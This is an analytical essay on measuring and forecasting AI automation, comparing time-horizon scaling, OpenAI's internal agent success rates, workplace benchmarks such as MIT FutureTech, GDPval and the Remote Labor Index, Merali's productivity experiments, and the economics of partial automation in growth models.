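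The paper tests the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a shared slope explains 91% of the variation within each series of results, or 95% after adjusting for models that used their compute inefficiently. The slope is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

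OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In that case, the paper predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

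The horizon has since grown much faster than the paper's forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that it doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month in autumn 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered it much too conservative, although the latest measurement at the time was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

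With a slope of 0.45, a tenfold longer horizon requires about 160 times as much effective compute. The estimates of compute and algorithmic progress are far below 160-fold growth a year. A likely reason is that developers now train models for long tasks by reinforcement learning, which lengthens the horizon more than the same compute spent on pretraining. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet. The power law may still hold for a fixed training method, but we can't use its slope to convert today's horizons into effective compute.

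### What AI completes inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures AI agents' success on tasks that the company's researchers actually give them. In October, agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These gains are 1.8 and 2.2 logits a year, more than twice the 0.876 in the calibration. But researchers may have changed what they delegate, which OpenAI warns could explain part of the rise (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

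The automated share depends on the completion rate, but also on how much work researchers delegate and how long they spend checking it. If they delegated half their work, measured in hours, and agents completed 46% of that, the share would be 23%, minus the time spent checking. Even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data, more than half had needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported.

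An OpenAI staff survey gives a more direct estimate. It asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team gets as much done with agents and 60% of its people, its speed-up is 1.67, so the automated share is 40%. The logistic calibration predicts 55% for October 2026. The survey question was hypothetical, but it avoids the confusion between speed and value.

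A logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month puts the 50% horizon on real work at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's horizon. The October figure is a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, partly because METR times its tasks with skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes.

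At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so reliability on short tasks barely improved. Extrapolating from tasks that take several hours to ones that take minutes is risky, but Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Firms that need dependable results will therefore see much less automation than the 50% horizon suggests.

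Success also varies widely by type of work. The figures come from OpenAI's report and from accounts of it, including TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
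| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

The top and bottom rows are 2.4 logits apart. Inference code would take almost three years to reach monitoring's current success rate at the calibration's pace, or 16 months at the pace of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks.

It is less clear whether this automation is worth the money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, enough to pay for 16 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for AI research. Going by the survey answer, the agents are worth only two-thirds of an extra colleague per person. But OpenAI pays less than list price and its researchers cost more than $150 an hour, so the agents may still be worth the money. METR has also compared AI and people at equal cost, using a public contest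 to train a small language model faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best of six models was the cheaper option only up to a budget of about $3,300.

The hardest tasks to automate may be those that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If such work made up 10% of AI research and models remained unable to do it, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at tenfold, however long their time horizon on checkable tasks became. At OpenAI, people still had most of the key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model, but some pretraining researchers had developed theirs in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

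## Workplace tasks: how much of real work current models can do

AI research is a small and unusual part of the economy. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, tested AI on tasks from ordinary jobs and had people who know those jobs grade its work. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), reports more than 60,000 grades on over 6,000 tasks. The study covers more occupations than any other test of AI on realistic work.

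### From job descriptions to test tasks

The researchers started with 18,786 task descriptions from O*NET. They used GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time each task takes, and kept the 62.6% of tasks that met this threshold. Because the threshold is low, the sample includes many tasks that only partly involve text. They then used GPT-5 to write six concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it.

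Graders needed at least six months' experience in the occupation and first had to confirm that an example was realistic and representative. They then read answers from five AI models, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The study covered 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with answers limited to 700 words.

Grades ran from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge the answer. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers earned at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

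An April version of the study covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 grades, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The July version has roughly twice as many tasks and more than three times as many grades.

### Crashing wave or rising tide

Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI improves suddenly on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or gradually on all of them ("rising tides"). They distinguish the two patterns by how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, only a narrow band of lengths separates tasks AI nearly always completes from tasks it nearly always fails. As models improve, this band moves towards longer tasks, and workers whose tasks fall within it see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. If the success rate falls gently, progress raises it a little for tasks of all lengths.

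The curve in the MIT data is gentle:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to the data from METR's original time-horizon paper, which consist mainly of software tasks, the coefficient was −1.08 instead of −0.27. The difference is large over the range of lengths found in real jobs. Here both slopes pass through the MIT result for 100-minute tasks:

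| Time a person needs | MIT slope | METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 55% | 35% |
| 10,000 minutes (about a working month) | 49% | 16% |

Most tasks in the survey take people between 1 and 10 hours. With METR's slope and a time horizon that grows tenfold a year, the steep part of the curve would pass through most of these tasks in about a year, and the average success rate would rise sharply. With the MIT slope, the average would rise slowly and predictably, so an automation function based on average success would be much less steep.

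Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between the two slopes. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope, from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the graders' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the whole difference. Single models also have gentle curves, so averaging over many models isn't the cause. The remaining explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while office work often doesn't.

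The design of the MIT test may also flatten the curve. Much of the time in a ten-hour job goes into finding documents, asking colleagues and correcting early mistakes. The test provides all the information in 150 words and limits the answer to 700 words, so a ten-hour task and a one-hour task are much alike for the model. If so, the gentle slope describes AI's answers to well-prepared questions better than its work on long projects.

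AI's success rate varies modestly by occupation, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Repair work scores high because the sample excludes its purely physical tasks. About half of the job families showed no reliable link between a task's length and AI's success at it.

Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. This suggests that two models with the same effective compute could be good at different tasks, even though effective compute treats a bigger training run and better algorithms as interchangeable. However, model size is only a rough proxy for training compute.

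### The pace and the 2030 projection

On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on task length. The odds of success therefore grew by roughly half each year.

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This figure isn't comparable with METR's 3.6 months. In their data, success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so even a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the corresponding task length. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. At 80% success, the task length never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied. OpenAI's agents seem to have been limited to similarly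 short tasks at the same success rate, about 15 minutes in October 2026.

If the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88–97% of the sampled work by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85–96% if the work must match an average worker's, and 78–91% if it must be better than average. The April version projected 80–95% by 2029, as quoted in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Extending that projection to 2030 with another year of growth in the odds of success gives 86–97%, so the larger sample has hardly changed the forecast.

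The July abstract leaves out a caveat from the April version, which the newsletter post Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides* quotes as saying that widespread automation in fields that can't tolerate errors "may still be some distance away". But the July text still projects near-perfect success, by the standard of an average worker, around 2035.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because compute growth may slow. However, the newest models they tested date from August 2025, and several measures of capability have risen faster since then. Even if the trend doesn't accelerate, models would reach a success rate of about 80% on 90-minute tasks in December 2026.

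### Whole projects and professional standards

Other tests give AI longer assignments and compare the results with professionals' work. For GDPval, OpenAI took about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US output, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which take four to seven hours. AI and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group of experts judged the results without knowing which were which. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles.

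When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, the leading models were approaching parity with the professionals. By December, the score was 70.9%, as Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports. Scores on the public tasks have since passed 85%, but they fall sharply on new ones. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, wrote additional tasks for the same 44 occupations:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended test | Difference (points) |
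|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Some models may score lower on the new tasks because developers tuned them to the public tasks or to very similar work. This explanation is more likely than the new tasks being harder, which wouldn't explain why Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extended test. If it is right, the scores of about 60% are the better guide to how models do on work they weren't tuned for.

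The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video animations and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects totaling more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and almost $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

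The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The odds of success on these whole projects grew 27-fold in about a year, compared with about 1.5-fold a year in the MIT data, so progress on them looks much more like a crashing wave.

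Epoch AI set the strictest standard by testing whether AI could do the work of its own staff. Its researcher Anson Ho tried this in February 2026, and AI failed at all of his tasks. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the detailed grading criteria.

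In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, and none met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On average, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did, however, match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model check its own work would not have fixed this.

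### Why the results differ

| Test | Typical task | Standard | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | Written answer to a prepared question | Usable without edits | Above 70% (2025) |
| GDPval, Mercor's extension | Professional document or file | Professional quality | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project of about 25 hours | As good as a paid professional | 41% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Assignment that requires gathering context | Good enough from an employee | No tasks, but 82% of criteria |

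Length explains part of the difference, because a project fails if any important part of it fails. Suppose a freelance project has ten parts and AI's chances on each are independent. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best AI completed 2.5% of projects, which corresponds to a success rate of 69% per part. Fable 5.2 completes 41%, which corresponds to 91.5% per part. An improvement of about 22 points per part would therefore increase the share of projects completed 16-fold.

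It also matters how much of the preparation is done before the model starts. In the MIT test, someone has already found the relevant facts and defined the question, which is often a large part of the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They concluded that even these tests' tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI's assignments leave more of the preparation to the model.

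The tests also have different standards. The MIT test counts an answer as a success if a manager would accept it as barely sufficient, but a freelance client might reject the same answer. The Remote Labor Index also includes video, sound and 3D design, where models have had less training than with text. The MIT figures come from models more than a year older than Fable 5.2, so the gap between the results would probably be wider if both tests had used the same models.

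### Average success is not the automatable share

Like benchmark scores, these averages don't show how many tasks AI does reliably. Suppose firms will automate a task only if AI gets it right at least 95% of the time. An average success rate of 70% could then mean that anywhere from zero to 74% of tasks can be automated. The share is zero if AI succeeds 70% of the time at every task, and 74% if it succeeds 95% of the time at that share of tasks and always fails at the rest.

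The MIT data can't narrow this range. Graders saw at most two examples of each O*NET task, and each example went to only five of the 41 models. To find out how reliably one model does one task, researchers would need to test it on many examples of that task.

Repeated trials are rare, but one test of financial analysis includes them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five independent attempts. Five correct answers in a row are weak evidence of 95% reliability, because a model that is right only 80% of the time would get all five right on about a third of questions. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average but completed no task well enough to replace an employee.

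If a task counts as automatable only once models succeed on it 95% of the time, gradual improvement across all tasks can produce a steep automation function. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded on 67% of the shortest tasks in the MIT data and 44% of the longest. If tasks differed only in length, and the odds of success kept growing by half each year, the shortest tasks would reach 95% in late 2029 and the longest in early 2032. The automatable share of the sampled tasks would stay at zero until late 2029, then rise to 100% in a little over two years. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, it would increase by about 2.5 orders of magnitude over that period, less than half of *GATE*'s default gap of 5.9.

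Gradual progress in average success can therefore produce a very steep rise in the share of tasks AI can automate. Real tasks differ in many ways besides length, which would spread the rise over a longer period. But the gentle slope in the MIT data isn't evidence that automation will be gradual. It does mean workers will see AI do their tasks fairly well for years before it does them reliably.

Firms may not need 95% reliability where checking is quick. The median task in the MIT data takes a person 165 minutes. If AI succeeds at such a task 70% of the time, and a worker spends 15 minutes checking each result and redoes the task when it is wrong, the expected human time is 15 + 0.3 × 165, or about 65 minutes, a saving of 61%. If checking takes an hour, the saving drops to 34%. In the growth models, an automated task needs no human labour, so neither case counts as automation, even though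 a firm could do the same work with fewer people.

### Work outside the sample

The MIT success rates apply only to the 62.6% of O*NET tasks that passed the filter. If AI can't do any of the others, an 80% success rate in late 2026 corresponds to a 50% success rate across all tasks. This assumes that the other tasks, many of which are physical, are about as important as those in the sample. O*NET doesn't give each task's share of hours or wages, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

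Even 50% is too high for tasks that are only partly text. A mechanic might have to diagnose a fault and write up the repair, which AI can do, but also carry out the repair, which it can't. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to be reorganised so that AI takes some tasks and people keep the rest. If text makes up half of the work in the sampled tasks, the figure falls from 50% to 25%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of the work that is text.

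Counting the excluded tasks as zero is not quite right either, because ordinary machines already do some physical work and robots do more each year. Language models are also a poor guide to what AI can do with images, sound or machinery.

The other tests need larger corrections. GDPval covers mainly digital jobs, and the Remote Labor Index covers only remote freelance work, so the 41% on the index is a share of a small part of the labour market. Epoch AI's 11 tasks all come from one research organisation. Even if they were a random sample of a larger body of work, zero successes out of 11 would still be compatible with AI being able to do up to about 24% of it.

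### Measured shares on the models' curves

The frontier in late 2026 is estimated at about 10^28 effective FLOP. At that level, *GATE*'s default share of tasks automated is still 10%, even with maximum inference, and Davidson's curve gives about 3% to 19% of cognitive tasks. The MIT results suggest 25% to 50% of all tasks if average success counts as automation.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that *GATE*'s full-automation requirement, T, is too high. Another is that the frontier is further along than the compute estimates suggest. The table shows how far either value would have to move, with everything else at its default, for *GATE* to match the MIT figures:

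| Share to match | T, if the largest run is 10^28 | Largest run, if T is 10^36.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (default) | 10^36.5 | 10^28 |
| 25% | 10^34.6 | 10^29.1 |
| 50% | 10^32.6 | 10^30.7 |

Better compute estimates could explain a share of 25%, because that would take a run of 10^29.1 effective FLOP, and the plausible range extends to 3 × 10^29. A share of 50% would be hard to explain this way, because it would take a run about 17 times larger than the top of that range.

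T is easier to adjust, because its default value hasn't yet been converted from 2020 algorithms to 2025 ones. Converting it raises the predicted share to 18% at the model's own rate of software progress, or to 50% at the sixfold yearly rate. Correcting this known error therefore removes most or all of the mismatch, without any new assumption about the frontier.

However, how researchers define automation matters at least as much. Fable 5.2 meets 82% of Epoch AI's criteria and completes 41% of freelance projects, but doesn't replace an Epoch AI employee on any task. The stricter tests are closer to Davidson's "readily automate" standard, and their results are consistent with a share of 3% to 19%. By *GATE*'s looser standard, which ignores whether automation would be profitable, 10% looks too low, unless most of the successes in the MIT test are too unreliable to count.

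The tests also can't show that T is lower, because they measure what AI can do now, not what the hardest tasks require. *GATE* gives 38% today with the original T of 10^36.5 if the gap fraction is 0.8, the highest value it allows, because automation then starts earlier and proceeds more slowly. A T of 10^32.6 with the default gap fraction gives 50%. Both shares are within the range of the MIT results, but full automation would take a training run about a million times larger than today's in the first case and only about 130 times larger in the second. At twelvefold growth a year, reaching those sizes would take five and a half years in the first case and two years in the second.

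## Experiments that vary training compute and measure the work done

The workplace tests grade what AI produces on its own, but Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measured how fast and how well professionals worked when given models trained with different amounts of compute. Merali assigned the models at random, so differences between the groups can't come from better workers choosing better models. The results show how much a stronger model helps the person using it, not what share of tasks AI could take over.

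### Translators

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the earliest of these experiments, in which 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, to measure their skill, and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. They earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for each translation that other experienced translators graded at least 6 out of 7.

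Access to any of the models cut the average time by 31%, from 601 seconds to 414. Among translators with a model, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. Each tenfold increase cut times by 21.1% for translators who had been slower on the unaided text, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

The 12.3% comes from a straight-line fit, in which each tenfold increase in compute saves about 51 seconds. Starting from the average of 414 seconds, that line reaches zero after eight orders of magnitude. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time. On that curve, each tenfold increase saves about 9% of the remaining time, so the translator's time never reaches zero. The models spanned only slightly more than two orders of magnitude of compute, which is too narrow a range to show which curve is right.

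### Consultants, data analysts and managers

Merali tested longer tasks in a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or with none, and tasks took 26 minutes on average. Some tasks involved analysis and writing. Others, which Merali calls agentic, required several steps and outside tools. In one, for example, participants built a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailed it. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if their work scored at least 5 out of 7. When registering the trial, Merali had planned for 16 models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers.

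Merali reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%. This figure is too high because it is the gain of $0.56 divided by $0.69, the regression's estimate for one reference group of workers without AI. The control group as a whole earned $0.98 a minute, so the gain is 50% to 57%, depending on whether the estimate adjusts for differences between tasks.

Even that overstates the time saved. Average time fell only from 1,600 seconds to about 1,500, a drop of 6% that could easily be chance. Earnings per minute rose much more because a few very fast workers can raise the average of everyone's rates. If two people each take 25 minutes on a $15 task, they each earn $0.60 a minute. If one then finishes in 5 minutes and the other needs 45, the average time is unchanged, but average earnings rise to $1.67 a minute.

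In Merali's main estimate, each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. This estimate treats workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having newer AI. Among workers with a model, ten times more training compute cut the time per task by about 6%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The central estimate for consultants is that more compute slowed them down.

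Merali estimated compute's contribution to progress by multiplying the effect of compute by the growth of compute in the sample, about sixfold a year. By this estimate, compute accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points of yearly progress, and Merali attributes the other 3.5 to algorithms. The abstract gives the split as 56% to 44%. But the effect of compute is so uncertain that the data are compatible with any split, from all compute to all algorithms. The estimate for compute probably also includes some algorithmic progress, since models with more compute tended to be newer.

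AI helped much less with agentic tasks. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks and by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic ones. Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so this is weak evidence about today's agents.

Workers with better models also didn't produce higher-quality work than workers with weaker ones. On non-agentic tasks, workers without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 and workers with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. Merali also had graders mark the models' unaided answers, which improved by 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute and averaged above 6 for the best models. People made the strong models' drafts worse, although they improved the drafts of weak models.

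| Outcome | Translation | Consulting, data analysis and management |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, any AI compared with none | 31% less | 6% less (not significant) |
| Time, per tenfold increase in compute | 12% less | 6% less (not significant) |
| Grade out of 7, per tenfold increase in compute | 0.25 higher | No change |

### A faster worker is not an automated task

Under the growth models' definition, the 31% time saving in translation doesn't count as automation, because a translator still worked on every text. If the time keeps falling by 12.3% with each tenfold increase in compute, a text that takes 414 seconds will take 215 after five more tenfold increases, and the automated share will still be zero. The measured savings are also consistent with the next model being good enough for clients to do without the translator, in which case the share would jump to 100%.

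The models' unaided answers are more informative, because they indicate when AI alone matches a worker. On Merali's fitted line, AI reaches an unaided professional's grade at about 10^23 FLOP and an assisted professional's at about 10^24.7 FLOP. The automation function is built from thresholds like these. However, these two apply only to short, self-contained tasks and come from 109 grades that scatter widely around the line.

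Random assignment makes the groups of workers alike, but the models they use differ in developer, training method and release date as well as in compute. The estimated effect of compute also depends on only 13 models, however many people take part. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give workers several sizes of one model, all trained by the same method.

### From saved time to national output

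Both of Merali's papers convert the results into a forecast for the US economy, using a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × labour's share of their cost × labour saved × share worth automating

Acemoglu's values are 19.9%, 57%, 27% and 23%, which multiply to 0.7% over ten years. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision.

In the translation paper, Merali arrives at 6.9% by raising the labour saved from 27% to 61%, which multiplies the result by 2.3, and the share of exposed tasks worth automating from 23% to 100%, which multiplies it by 4.3. Most of the increase therefore comes from the second change, which does not depend on better models.

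Merali justifies the 100% by noting that running the models for all the translators cost less than a dollar. That argument works for short texts but not for long agent work, on which the median OpenAI researcher spends $2,400 a day at list prices. The 61% is based on the assumptions that models trained with 10^30 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more than the largest models in the experiment, will be on sale by 2030, and that gains in other occupations grow with compute in the same proportion as in translation.

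The later paper forecasts a gain of 20%, but the calculation contains an error. Merali starts from the 81% gain in earnings per minute and adds five years of progress at 8% a year, so that workers produce 175% more per hour on exposed tasks. Merali then enters 175% as the share of labour saved. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the labour, and even saving all of it would give a gain of only 11.3%.

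| Assumption | Labour saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's calculation | 175% | 19.9% |
| 175% more output per hour, converted to labour saved | 64% | 7.2% |
| 6% less time on average, then 8% less each year for five years | 38% | 4.3% |
| 6% less time on average, no further progress | 6% | 0.7% |

The formula leaves out any shift in the economy towards the tasks that AI makes cheap, which could make the gains larger. It also holds the share of exposed tasks at 19.9% however much compute grows, so these forecasts omit the rise in the automatable share that drives growth in Davidson's model and *GATE*.

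### When better accuracy stops paying

Acemoglu's 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compared the cost of computer-vision systems with the wages they would save. Automation made economic sense for only about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team expect automation to come in two phases, quickly for tasks already worth automating and later for the rest, once costs fall or new business models emerge.

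Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extend this approach by letting firms choose how much of a task to automate. They start with a scaling law for a vision model that sorts images into categories:

loss = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + γ/M^c + G)

D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. All the constants except G depend on the number of categories, which represents the task's complexity. To fit the law, Li and colleagues trained models with 7,300 to 88 million parameters on tasks with 2, 10, 100 and 500 categories.

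They then convert the loss into labour:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the image, H_AI is the AI's loss, and H_required is the loss of a competent worker. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, H_task is 0.69. If a worker's loss is 0.09 and the AI's is 0.24, the AI saves (0.69 − 0.24)/(0.69 − 0.09), or 75%, of the labour. The formula relies on psychological experiments in which people's decision time rose in proportion to their uncertainty.

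It also assumes that people continue exactly where the AI stops and lose no time checking its work. Merali's results make this doubtful, because workers lowered the quality of the strongest models' drafts. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

With two categories, a small system saves 80% of the labour and a larger one saves 91%. With 500 categories, the same two systems save 35% and 75%. The prices that Li and colleagues assume give the following costs for the two-category task, leaving out the small cost of running the system:

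| Cost over five years | Small system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Training images | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Computation for training | $0.2 million | $19.2 million |
| Total | $3.8 million | $23.3 million |

Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million over five years on workers who sort good parts from faulty ones. The small system saves $8.0 million in wages, for a net gain of $4.2 million. The larger system saves another $1.1 million but costs another $19.4 million.

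Under the same scaling law, a better mix of images, training steps and parameters could reach 91% for about $11 million in total. The last 11 percentage points would then cost about $7.6 million, still seven times what they save. The manufacturer's best option is to stop a little above 80% and keep people for the rest.

If ten such manufacturers shared one system, their combined labour bill would be $100 million. The last 11 points would save them about $10.7 million and still cost $7.6 million, so the better system would be worth buying.

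Sharing systems between firms has an equally large effect in the national results. If every firm builds its own, automation is worthwhile for tasks that make up 10.8% of the pay for vision work (2.4 points from full automation and 8.4 from partial). If firms in the same industry group share systems, the total rises to 96.7%. With one system per task for the whole economy, it is 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation. Even then, these tasks account for less than 4% of all US labour pay, because most work isn't visual.

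Complexity still matters when an industry group shares systems. Airport security screeners sort images into a few categories, and automation is worthwhile for nearly all of their vision work, or 24% of their time. Zoologists may have to choose among about 260 categories. Vision tasks take up 13% of their time, but automating them is worthwhile for only 6%.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. One of them, Martin Fleming, said at a conference that full automation is limited to relatively few tasks, according to Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*. Their figures support this only if each firm builds its own systems. AI developers already sell the same general-purpose models to firms in every industry, which is closer to the case where firms share systems and nearly all the automation is full.

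### How falling costs narrow the gap

A task is technically automatable if AI can do it, and economically automatable if the AI also costs less than the labour it saves. *GATE* makes a similar distinction using the cost of running digital workers. For vision work, the technically automatable share is 100%, but costs reduce the economically automatable share to 10.8% when every firm builds its own systems.

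In the small system above, engineers account for 91% of the cost and computation for 5%, so few additional firms would automate even if computation were free. Many more would automate if they could use a ready-made model that needed no engineering project. Computation makes up about half the cost of reaching 91%, though, even with the cheapest mix, so cheaper chips mainly help firms automate more of a task they have already begun to automate.

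The main cost of using language models is often running them, and that cost is falling quickly. Merali cites a venture capital firm's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling tenfold a year. At that rate, if a task costs $100 with AI and $20 with a person, AI would become cheaper after about eight months.

The economic share would therefore follow the technical share with a delay. On *GATE*'s default line, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the technical share rises by about 16 percentage points a year. If every newly automatable task initially cost five times as much as human labour, the economic share would trail by about 11 points. If costs fell only threefold a year, it would trail by 24 points. Cheaper computation doesn't shorten the delay where a person has to check every result, because the cost of checking depends on wages.

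## Economic data: spending, productivity and the labour share

Task-level tests cover only part of the economy, while spending and output figures cover all of it. For their simulations, Epoch AI and Davidson used these figures to estimate how much work machines had already taken over. Epoch AI estimated about 10% for *GATE*, and Davidson less than 1%.

### Why one estimate is 10% and the other under 1%

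Epoch AI gives two arguments for its figure in *GATE*. The first is that spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which implies an automated share of 10% under the model's production function. The second is that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found a net change of about 10% in the "task content of production" between 1987 and 2017, which they inferred from labour's share of income, productivity in each sector and the movement of workers between sectors.

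The second argument is weaker because its figure measures a change over thirty years, whereas *GATE* needs a level. The figure also includes industrial machinery, and it is net, so new work for people offsets some of the automation.

Davidson compared AI revenue with the value of cognitive tasks, though he allows that AI may add more to output than its sellers earn.

Some of the difference comes from scope. Epoch AI counts all computing, including the payroll software that replaced clerks decades ago, while Davidson counts only AI and weights tasks by their value in 2020. Work that computers had made cheap long before then therefore gets little weight.

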